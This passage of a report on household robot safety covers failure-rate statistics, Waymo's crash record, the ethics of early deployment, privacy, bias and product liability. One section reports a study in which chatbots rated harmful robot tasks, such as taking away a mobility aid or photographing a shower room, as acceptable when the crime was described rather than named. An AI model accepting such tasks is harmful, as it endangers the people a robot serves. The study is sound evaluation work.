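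Using this method to show that a good system is safe is much harder, because the failure rate in chosen scenes can differ from the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a robot pulls something over in ten of 100 test scenes with tangled cords. If such scenes come up once in 10,000 tasks, they cause one accident per 100,000 tasks. If they come up once in 100 tasks, they cause one per 1,000. The tester therefore needs to know how common tangled cords are, which can only be learned from data collected in real homes.

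### Bounds for environments the robot has never seen

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, trained policies that come with an upper limit on how badly they perform on average in new environments, measured, for example, by how often they collide. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning here that the limit holds with a high probability that the engineer chooses.

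The method trains a probability distribution over policies, P, from which the robot draws the one it runs. For costs between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound is:

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N training environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

P₀ is a distribution chosen before training, KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved P from P₀, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The square-root term is a penalty for evaluating the policy in the same environments it trained on. If the policy has merely memorised them, P is usually far from P₀ and the penalty is large.

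Suppose a policy trains in 1,000 homes and ends up with no failures there, with KL = 10 and δ = 0.05. The bound on its failure rate in new homes is about 9%, or about 1.7% with a tighter version of the formula that suits very low failure rates. If the company instead tested the finished policy once in each of 1,000 new homes and saw no failures, the 3/n rule would give a bound of 0.3%.

PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when a company cannot spare homes for a separate test. Majumdar and colleagues demonstrated it in simulations of obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a small drone flying past obstacles. Like conformal prediction, its guarantee holds only on average and assumes that new homes resemble the examples. A bound of 1.7% is also far too high for the risk of serious injury.

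### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct the simulator. Their method, SureSim, recreates some real trials in simulation, measures how far the two results differ on average, and adds this difference to the result of a much larger set of simulations:

estimate = average of all the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

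Suppose a simulator predicts failure in 2% of 10,000 cases. The company then runs 100 real trials and simulates the same 100 set-ups. The simulator predicts three failures, and five occur. The corrected failure rate is:

2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%

The 4% figure is more trustworthy if the simulator predicted the right failures. The 95% margins below are rough because they use a normal approximation, which is crude for so few failures.

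| Evidence | Estimated failure rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 real trials alone | 5% | ± 4.3 points |
| Combined, where the three predicted failures were among the five real ones | 4% | ± 2.8 points |
| Combined, where all three predicted failures were wrong | 4% | ± 5.5 points |

In the last case, adding 10,000 simulations makes the estimate less certain than using the real trials alone. Running a million more simulations would hardly help, since almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

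Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern on a real Franka arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They compared real and simulated scores for picking up an object and putting it on a plate or in a box. A correlation of 1 would mean the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they show no such relationship.

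| Policy and test | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task, tested with many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, a general robot model, with four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0 with three of those positions | about −0.05 | None |

For the third result, the researchers left out the position that was hard both in simulation and in reality, and the simulator could not predict the smaller differences that remained. A company could easily get a good correlation by mixing easy and hard tests, even if its simulator cannot predict which ordinary trial will go wrong.

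A saving of 20–25% is useful to a laboratory but does little to reduce three million hours. In the best case, SureSim narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. The scores measured how well the arm completed its task, not whether it hurt anyone. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to fine manipulation, using detailed 3D reconstructions of real scenes. Better reconstructions may raise the correlation, but the correction will still need data from real failures, and nobody wants to cause serious injuries to collect it.

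Researchers can also choose their real trials more carefully. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of deciding which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test when there is time for only 100 trials. Choosing trials carefully gives a better picture of where a policy fails, but even if all 100 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule.

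### How self-driving cars got their evidence

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes their example for deaths. By the 3/n rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

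Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before release. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

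| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers, and that gap is too large to be chance. Waymo still says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, so even this large record doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's original question.

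The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute read the crash reports, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. This is strong support, though the analysis covers an earlier period and still relies on mileage that Waymo supplied.

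Results also varied from city to city. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles from Austin. Human drivers, at their average rate across the four cities, would have about two crashes in that distance, so the Austin figure means very little. A robot maker with plenty of data from flats and almost none from houses with stairs would likewise know very little about how safe its robot is in those houses.

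### What Waymo's critics object to

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics consider the comparison too easy because the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. They say the gap may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. In response, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo, even compared with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. That answers much of the objection about old cars, but it doesn't show how Waymo would compare with sober, attentive drivers.

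Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. The company was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. It now gives more than 500,000, which would cut his estimate to about two years. But he pointed out that the calculation assumes software updates never add a defect, and a larger fleet doesn't make that assumption more realistic.

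A good average safety record can hide a specific danger. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts dozens of incidents and at least two failed attempts at a fix. Waymo replied that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do and have improved since the update.

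Both sides can be right, because Waymo may have prevented many injuries overall while leaving one fault that put children at risk. Similarly, a household robot could have a low injury rate across all chores but keep making the same mistake with hot drinks. A company should therefore report injuries by type as well as in total, and restrict the affected chore until a fix has worked.

### What carries over to homes

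Waymo's staged expansion would also suit robots. A maker could begin with robots that handle towels in adult-only flats, and add stairs, children and hot liquids only after collecting evidence on the previous step.

A large fleet could also reach this amount of exposure. At the 25 miles an hour used in Kalra and Paddock's example, Waymo's record amounts to about 11 million hours. 1X's factory was built to make 10,000 robots a year. If 1X sold one year's output and each robot worked four hours a day, together they would run for three million hours in 75 days.

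American rules require self-driving companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not volunteer their mileage. Robot makers should publicly report both injuries and hours of operation, for each software version and kind of home, so that others can calculate injury rates.

Other parts of the precedent don't apply to general-purpose robots. A self-driving car only has to drive, on roads with lanes, signals and a legal code, and Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). No such code covers where a knife may be left in a home or who goes first in a hallway. Testers can list 14 driving skills, but nobody has a comparable list for housework.

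Homes also lack a human baseline to compare robots against. Police files and traffic counts give crashes per mile for human drivers. Hospital reports, like those the ASIMOV questions are based on, record that someone was burned while ironing, but not how many hours people ironed without a burn. Researchers could combine these reports with surveys of how people spend their time to get a rough injury rate. For some chores, that baseline would be very hard to match. People almost never seriously hurt anyone by folding towels, so a robot could be quite safe at it and still be more dangerous than a person.

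Accidents at home are also easier to miss than car crashes, which usually leave damage, witnesses or an insurance claim. If a robot bruises an elderly man who lives alone, the company may never hear about it unless the robot's sensors register the contact. Robot makers should log every hard contact automatically and follow up with the household.

The missing baseline also weakens an argument for early release. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument works because human drivers injure and kill so many people during those years. Folding towels by hand takes up some people's free time but injures hardly anyone, so waiting for a safer towel-folding robot does little harm. The argument is stronger for jobs that often hurt the people who do them, such as lifting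 patients.

### Can the evidence be had without deployment?

A company can get the evidence on frequent failures and known hazards before it sells any robots. About 3,000 harm-free hours in test homes would rule out rates above one serious injury per 1,000 hours, and a deliberate search for failures would probably expose a robot as bad as Autoware.Universe much sooner. Sinha and colleagues argue that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, so they want developers to rely mainly on simulations, benchmarks and small numbers of real trials. They also want developers to score failures by severity and continue testing after release.

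Measuring the rate of rare, serious injuries across many kinds of home requires deploying a large fleet of robots in real homes. People who want safety established before deployment can reasonably demand that a robot pass every available offline test. If they also demand statistical proof that it causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours, they are in effect asking for a ban.

This helps the case for early deployment, but people could be hurt while the data is being collected. If a robot's true rate is one serious injury per 100,000 hours, 1,000 robots will seriously injure someone about every 25 days, and collecting three million hours of data would mean about 30 injuries. With 100 robots, the first injury would come after about 250 days on average. A company should therefore start with few robots and decide in advance how many injuries, and of what kind, will make it stop.

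Limiting what a robot can do before testing it reduces the amount of evidence needed. A laboratory can measure in an afternoon how hard an arm hits a dummy's head at the highest speed its motors can produce. That result holds in every home and after every software update, as long as the hardware stays the same and the robot's hands are empty. If the impact is too weak to fracture a skull, nobody needs millions of hours of testing to rule out that injury from the arm. Statistical testing then has to cover only the remaining dangers, and banning the robot from handling kettles would remove one of them.

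Companies can also learn faster by counting near misses. Suppose one hard bump in 1,000 causes a serious injury. A target of one serious injury per million hours then allows one hard bump per 1,000 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 robots could check this in less than a day. But the one-in-1,000 ratio is a guess until enough people have been hurt to measure it, and it will be different for toddlers. Counting hard bumps also doesn't measure the risk of poisoning or fire, so each of those needs its own early sign, such as a bottle of bleach left open or a cloth left on a hob.

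## Who may be exposed to an unfinished robot, and on what terms?

If robots injure people while a company is still collecting safety evidence, some of those hurt will probably be children, visitors or patients who never agreed to be near a robot. Medical researchers have rules about whom they may expose to an untested treatment, and some philosophers want similar rules for untested technology.

### Early deployment as an experiment

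In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. A general-purpose robot in a home clearly fits this definition, while a new bridge of a familiar design does not. Releasing such a robot is therefore an experiment on society, even if the company doesn't call it one.

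Van de Poel thinks it is unworkable to require informed consent from everyone affected, because nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown, and a single refusal could block a very useful technology. In a block of flats, those affected include the neighbours, since a robot could cause a fire that endangers them. If 60 neighbours each independently had a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

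He starts instead from the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule, three codes for research on people. He matches their articles to the principles of medical ethics and adapts them to technology, which gives him sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first. 2. Monitor the risks while respecting privacy. 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonable. 5. Scale up deliberately. 6. Stay flexible and avoid getting locked in to the technology. 7. Do not undermine people's resilience. |
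| Do good | 8. Have reason to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respect autonomy | 10. Inform the people involved. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Give the people involved a say. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Be fair | 14. Keep vulnerable people out, protect them more, or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Keep harm reversible, or compensate for it. |

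1X's plan for NEO partly meets these conditions. The company first placed the robot in its employees' homes, and its ban on cooking limits a serious risk. But 1X also wants to increase its factory's capacity tenfold by the end of 2027, according to SmartMania. That would count as deliberate scaling only if each increase depended on how safely the existing robots had behaved.

Condition 11 is the hardest to meet. A US litigator wrote on Mondaq in 2026 that the US has no coherent regulatory framework for humanoid robots in homes. Without outside approval, a company decides what risks its customers' neighbours will face. A body like a hospital's ethics committee could review the company's plan before release, including how many injuries would make the company stop.

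Some philosophers doubt that "experiment" is the right word. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, describes Kroes's argument that control loses its usual scientific meaning once a technology is used in society. He has a point, since no company can control whether a family leaves a skateboard on the stairs. But this lack of control makes monitoring more important, because if a company releases a robot without monitoring the results, people run the risks of an experiment and nobody learns anything from it.

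### People who never agreed

The buyer can consent when she orders the robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require her to confirm that she has read and accepts the company's privacy policy, but they require no confirmation from her partner, her children or her cleaner.

Parents often make risky decisions for their children, so their consent carries some weight. The Declaration of Helsinki, however, allows research on vulnerable groups only if those groups stand to benefit. A toddler gains almost nothing from a robot that folds towels, so the family should keep it away from her or run it while she is out. A disabled child who can send the robot to fetch her toys gains far more, so her parents have a better reason to accept some risk.

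A visitor can choose to leave because of the robot only if she knows about it. The signal lights at NEO's ears mean little to a guest who has never seen the robot. The simplest solution is for the host to tell visitors about the robot and switch it off if anyone objects.

Refusing exposure to an unfinished robot is harder for people who work in the home. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, and a private house is a workplace for a cleaner or a paid carer. These workers may fear losing their jobs if they refuse to work beside a robot. 1X's employees could feel similar pressure to take one home, and their families may have even less say.

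A patient with dementia may not understand what the robot is, and a patient who cannot walk cannot get away from it. The right to withdraw does little to protect these patients unless someone else can exercise it for them. A relative or advocate with no stake in the trial should be able to stop it, and carers should treat repeatedly pushing the robot away as a refusal.

### Does caution harm people who need help?

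Delaying a robot's release can also harm people. Someone who cannot bend down may wait hours for a carer to pick up her phone. If companies wait five years to release a robot that could do this, she loses five years of help, and injury statistics will not include that loss.

In research ethics, the Helsinki Declaration permits doctors to try an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one is available. By analogy, a disabled woman who cannot find a carer has a better reason to accept an unfinished robot than a family that wants help folding towels. Van de Poel's conditions do not include such an exception, but adding one would be sensible for adults who make the choice themselves.

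Some of the tasks that would help her most, such as fetching things and opening doors, are not the most dangerous, and they are among the first that 1X promises NEO will do alone. But she may also be less able to get out of the way if the 30-kilogram robot falls, so NEO could be both more useful and more dangerous to her than to other buyers.

There is little evidence so far that general-purpose robots provide this kind of help. In its home trials, Figure counted toys, towels and made beds but did not measure whether anybody needed less care. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Wright on earlier care robots, which were supposed to reduce the work of caring for older people but increased it in practice. Newer robots may do better, but a company that uses disabled people's needs to justify early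 release should measure whether its robot meets those needs.

Defenders of early release can also point out that families already live with ladders, gas hobs, kitchen knives and large dogs, all of which injure people, including children who never consented to them. It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that a robot carry no risk.

People understand the risks of household objects such as knives far better than those of a robot. A parent knows what a knife can do and that it will stay in the drawer until somebody takes it out. A robot might move the knife to a low shelf, and even the robot's maker doesn't know how often that will happen. The robot is still an experiment, unlike a knife or van de Poel's familiar bridge. Comparing robots to knives will become fairer as people gain experience with robots.

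The benefit argument therefore supports early access for adults who need the help, understand that the robot is unfinished, and live alone or with others who agree. It is a much weaker reason to put the same robot in a house with a toddler so that her parents have more free time.

### What the robot records and who sees it

Buyers may also give the manufacturer recordings of their homes in exchange for a robot. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, calls this a social contract that anyone who buys NEO has accepted, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask people who pre-order to agree to let operators look into their homes.

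1X's detailed promises give owners of its NEO robot more freedom to refuse. SmartMania reports that owners can opt out of sharing training data at any time and still use the robot. In an FAQ quoted by TechRadar, 1X says it doesn't sell this data or use it to build a profile of the owner.

Even if an owner refuses to let 1X train on her data, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers so that it can complete a task by itself, although 1X says it does not store the data there. The owner can keep remote operators out by never booking a session, but then she has to do the harder chores herself.

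Blurring faces only partly protects the owner's privacy. NEO's cameras are at about the eye level of an adult, and SmartMania points out that a blurred face does not hide the letters on the table. An operator may still be able to read the owner's name and bank balance.

People in the home may also need protection from the robot's owner. SmartMania reports that owners can steer NEO from anywhere in the world, using an app and a virtual-reality headset. This is useful for checking whether the stove is off, but a controlling husband could use it to follow his wife from room to room. Rules about when a company's operators may connect would not stop him. Every adult in the home, not only the owner, should be able to see who is connected and end the session.

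When buyers order NEO, they accept 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the pre-order terms. It lists contact details, payments, cookies and browsing activity, but does not mention video, sound or maps of the home recorded by a robot. It allows 1X to pass personal information to the police, or to another company in a merger or sale, and buyers need to know whether the same rules will apply to footage of their bedrooms. Accepting this policy is not informed consent to what NEO records, so 1X should ask for that consent, with specific terms, before it delivers a robot.

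The leaked Roomba pictures show how much can go wrong even after people sign an agreement. iRobot, which makes the vacuum cleaner, collected images from the homes of testers and employees to train its software. In a 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in some of these images. The workers shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a child and the one of the woman on the toilet. The leak became public in December 2022.

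iRobot replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined agreements that testers had signed. The main one, about 1,300 words long, allowed iRobot to use video and images for machine learning. None of the agreements the magazine saw explicitly told testers that other people would look at personal images to label them. iRobot said that separate terms applied to tests that collected images for labelling.

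According to the company, the agreement also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children. This is a poor safeguard in a house where children live. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objected that one person had to consent for the whole household.

The images came from a small robot with a floor-level view of the room. A humanoid's cameras capture more, and it can open doors. 1X is more open than iRobot was about people looking through the cameras, but a buyer also needs to know who handles the recordings afterwards. The terms should state whether outside contractors label the recordings, in which countries, and when the company deletes them. They should also explain what happens to models already trained on the data, since deleting a video does not undo the training.

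Guests and children complicate any such agreement. The litigator on Mondaq notes that American rules require verifiable parental consent for passively collecting data from children under 13. Illinois requires informed written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers. A robot that recognises faces would have trouble meeting that requirement at a birthday party. Companies could avoid much of the problem by processing faces on the robot, deleting the results immediately, and keeping no recordings while visitors are present.

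### Would a robot treat everyone the same?

A robot could also treat people unequally once it is in the home. Azeem and colleagues tested this in language models, which many developers use to plan what a robot should do. Their first experiment used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B:

1. The researchers wrote a robot's decision as an unfinished sentence. In one, an office cleaning robot has to predict whether a room is clean, acceptable or dirty.
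2. They described the person involved by gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age, and changed only that description.
3. They read off the probability the model gave to each possible ending. A robot built this way would act on the likeliest one.

GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room if the occupant was described as a "gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, but not if the occupant was described as "Romani". It was on average 67 percentage points more likely to pick a non-disabled person than a disabled one to cook dinner. It was also 42 points more likely to pick a woman than a man to do the laundry. Mistral assigned Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people at least a 70% probability of being a high security risk.

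The bias sometimes also ran against advantaged groups. For example, GPT-3.5 gave white and able-bodied people a low priority for rescue. But a robot should not choose whom to rescue by ethnicity, whichever group this favors.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave four chatbots 31 harmful tasks and a set of ordinary ones such as making coffee. The chatbots had to rate how difficult each task would be for a robot and, in one version of the test, whether it was acceptable. Some of the harmful tasks were also impossible to do properly, such as telling criminals from other visitors at the entrance to a building. Azeem and colleagues counted these failures:

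| Failure | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated a harmful task as acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Rated a harmful task as feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Rated an impossible task as feasible | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, which can leave her unable to move. They often rejected a crime when it was named but accepted it when it was only described. For example, all four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A filter that looks for criminal words would also miss that instruction.

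The researchers call a model unsafe if it fails even once, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. This standard is reasonable for deciding whether a model may control a robot without other protections. The failure counts are less useful for estimating how often a robot would do harm, because the researchers ran each prompt only once per condition, and a chatbot that calls theft feasible may be right about the difficulty even if it would refuse to steal. Whether an act is harmful can also depend on context, since handing over a photograph and asking for $200 could be blackmail or an ordinary sale in a gallery.

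In the 2024 preprint, the researchers gave text to language models and no robot moved, although King's College London's announcement of the later journal version, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, describes them prompting robots. The experiments show that these models could propose discriminatory or criminal actions, but not whether a vision-language-action model would carry them out or whether a separate check would stop it. The chatbots date from December 2023, so their failure counts are a poor guide to today's models.

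A physical robot could also discriminate in ways that tests with text prompts cannot reveal. Azeem and colleagues cite audits which found that software for detecting people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. If a robot slows down only when it detects someone, these errors make it more dangerous to those groups.

Developers could test for this by having people from different groups make the same request in the same room, then comparing how often the robot obeys, how close it comes and how soon it slows down. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 90% correct responses, they would need about 430 trials with each group. A company that plans to sell 10,000 robots could afford this, and much of the testing could use recorded scenes. The new journal version also calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine,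 which would give companies a reason to run such tests.

### Trust, companionship and dependence

People may also come to trust a robot more than they should. An owner who has watched it water the plants for a month may let it carry hot soup near a baby. People may make this mistake more easily if the robot speaks fluently.

Researchers have paid less attention to this question than to collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which concentrate on physical safety. Fewer deal with social and ethical questions, even though users' trust and sense of safety also affect how safe a robot is in practice.

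Companion robots make the problem more pressing because their makers want people to become attached to them. On 30 June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech introduced the U1, a line of lifelike humanoids for emotional companionship. The cheapest model, which has only part of a torso, costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). By early July UBTech had more than 13,000 pre-orders, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

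Days after the launch, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on companion humanoids, and experts and regulators called for clear ethical limits. UBTech answered that its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". This clarifies the company's marketing, but it won't stop a lonely owner from treating one as a partner. Limits on the robot's behavior would be more useful. For example, it should not plead with its owner not to go out, or use her sadness to sell her an upgrade.

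UBTech also claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, but Azeem and colleagues count sorting people by emotion among the impossible tasks and point out that scientists dispute whether emotions fall into fixed types. Even if the claim is correct, the robot could be wrong almost one time in ten. Such errors hardly matter in small talk, but they would if a family visited less often because they expected the robot to notice when their grandmother was depressed.

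Dependence can affect carers as well as patients. The care robots in Wright's research left workers with more work and fewer skills. If carers lose practice at a task because a robot usually does it, they will be less able to take over when the robot breaks down. Van de Poel's seventh condition is meant to prevent this kind of lost resilience.

Relying on a robot for care weakens the right to withdraw. A family can easily return a robot after a month if it only folded towels. If they have dismissed their carer, they may have to keep a robot they no longer trust, and they will be in difficulty if the company closes or raises the subscription. A care service that replaces visits with a robot should therefore keep enough trained staff to resume those visits on the day the robot fails.

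## Who answers for harm done by a robot that learns?

Van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment include making clear who is responsible for what and compensating people for irreversible harm. Both are difficult when a robot hurts someone by doing something its maker never programmed and its owner never asked for.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some of these cases nobody deserves to be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

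1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the user, because it tells her how the machine will behave. If she burns her house down with a candle that works normally, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A machine that learns changes its behaviour during use, so the maker can no longer predict what it will do and no manual can describe it.
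4. Neither the maker nor the user then has enough control to be responsible.

One of his examples is a robot pet, an imagined successor to Sony's AIBO. It learns that galloping saves battery power. While galloping round the flat, it runs into a small child and injures him. Neither the maker nor the parents had programmed or told it to gallop.

The argument for a responsibility gap fits best when a robot learns by itself in the home. Companies such as 1X mostly collect recordings, retrain the model and send out a new version, so they choose when the robot's behaviour changes and can test each change first. They still cannot predict every movement, but their control over updates narrows the gap.

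### Paying without being to blame

An obvious reply is that the company chose to release a machine it could not predict. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground is to blame for letting it loose, even though she cannot foresee which child it will bite.

Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote about lifts that learn, he allows that the maker might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative, and thinks society cannot do without learning machines for jobs such as diagnosing cancer where there is no specialist. That defence is reasonable for a diagnostic tool in a remote village but poor for a robot that folds towels, because people can fold towels by hand.

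On this view, a company's blame for an accident depends on what it did beforehand. A company that tested for known hazards and stopped its fleet after near misses may deserve little blame for a freak injury, but the injured person still has medical bills.

The law can make the company pay those bills without blaming it. Legal responsibility therefore does not require moral responsibility, although Matthias mostly discusses the two together. A company can spread the cost of injuries across thousands of customers and change the robot, while a visitor can do neither. Liability without fault settles who pays, but it does not give the victim someone to blame or guarantee her an explanation.

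### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite mistake, blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest human operator.

Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation.

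A household robot's remote operator, who works with a delay and a limited sense of the room, could easily end up in the same position. If the software hands her control half a second before a cup tips over, the log will record that a person was in charge. Matthias thinks nobody would blame a technician who lost a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm when radio signals took 20 minutes to arrive. The household operator's delay is far shorter, but she also has far less time to act before a drink spills.

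Some operators will also be careless. To tell carelessness from bad luck, investigators need to know how much warning the operator had, what she could see and how many robots she was supervising. A company should not treat her as in control until she has had time to understand the scene.

### A scalded visitor in the United States

Suppose a company updates the software on a man's robot. A week later, he asks the robot to bring a visitor some tea. A remote worker guides the robot while it fills the cup, then hands control back to the software. As the robot crosses the room, a dog runs past. The robot stops abruptly, and the tea scalds the visitor's arm.

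American product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. A litigator writing on Mondaq describes three kinds of claim and thinks none fits a home robot neatly.

In a design claim, the visitor would argue that the robot's design was unreasonably dangerous because it brakes hard even when holding a hot drink. The litigator asks what counts as the design if the network keeps changing. For a robot that receives updates from the company, a sensible answer is the version running on the day of the accident. In many states, the visitor would also have to show that a safer design was feasible, and the Aalto University test of gentler stops with a full container would help her do so.

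In a manufacturing claim, the claimant would argue that this particular robot was faulty, perhaps because of a bad motor in its wrist. This claim is simpler, but engineers may have to work out which supplier's part failed.

She could also claim that the company failed to warn people about the danger. The litigator thinks this may be the easiest claim to bring now. But it protects visitors poorly, because a better warning in the owner's manual would not have reached her.

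If the worker overfilled the cup, the visitor may also have a negligence claim. She could sue the company, because employers are usually liable for their employees' carelessness at work, but her case would be harder if the worker was an independent contractor. The litigator expects the first serious cases to resemble the early ones about Tesla's Autopilot, with manufacturers arguing that the user misused the product or failed to supervise it.

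### The same accident in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the visitor has to prove that she was injured, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to show that anyone was careless, and she can claim even though somebody else bought the robot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer.

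A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, which directly addresses Matthias's problem. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

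A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software under its control, such as this update. However, if the company sends out another update next week that makes the robot brake more gently, the visitor cannot rely on that alone to prove that the earlier version was defective.

It is less clear whether the directive covers the remote worker's mistakes. It covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, but not services in general. The software and video link for remote operation probably qualify, but a worker's careless pouring may not, so the visitor might need a separate claim under national law. If the robot was also defective, though, the company cannot reduce what it owes her because the worker or the owner also made a mistake.

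The biggest practical change concerns evidence. Once the visitor has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the visitor shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. She doesn't have to explain how the neural network works. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

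One defence brings back part of the responsibility gap. A company escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defence should therefore fail for spilled tea, which any laboratory can study with a cup of water, but it might succeed for a truly new kind of failure. Countries may remove the defence for specific types of product if they can justify it.

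### Which robots and countries the directive covers

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot sold before then stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone in 2028. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a later modification may bring an older product under the new rules. Unless product safety law sets another test, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the danger. An update that lets a towel-folding robot cook would probably qualify, but one that only improves its folding would not.

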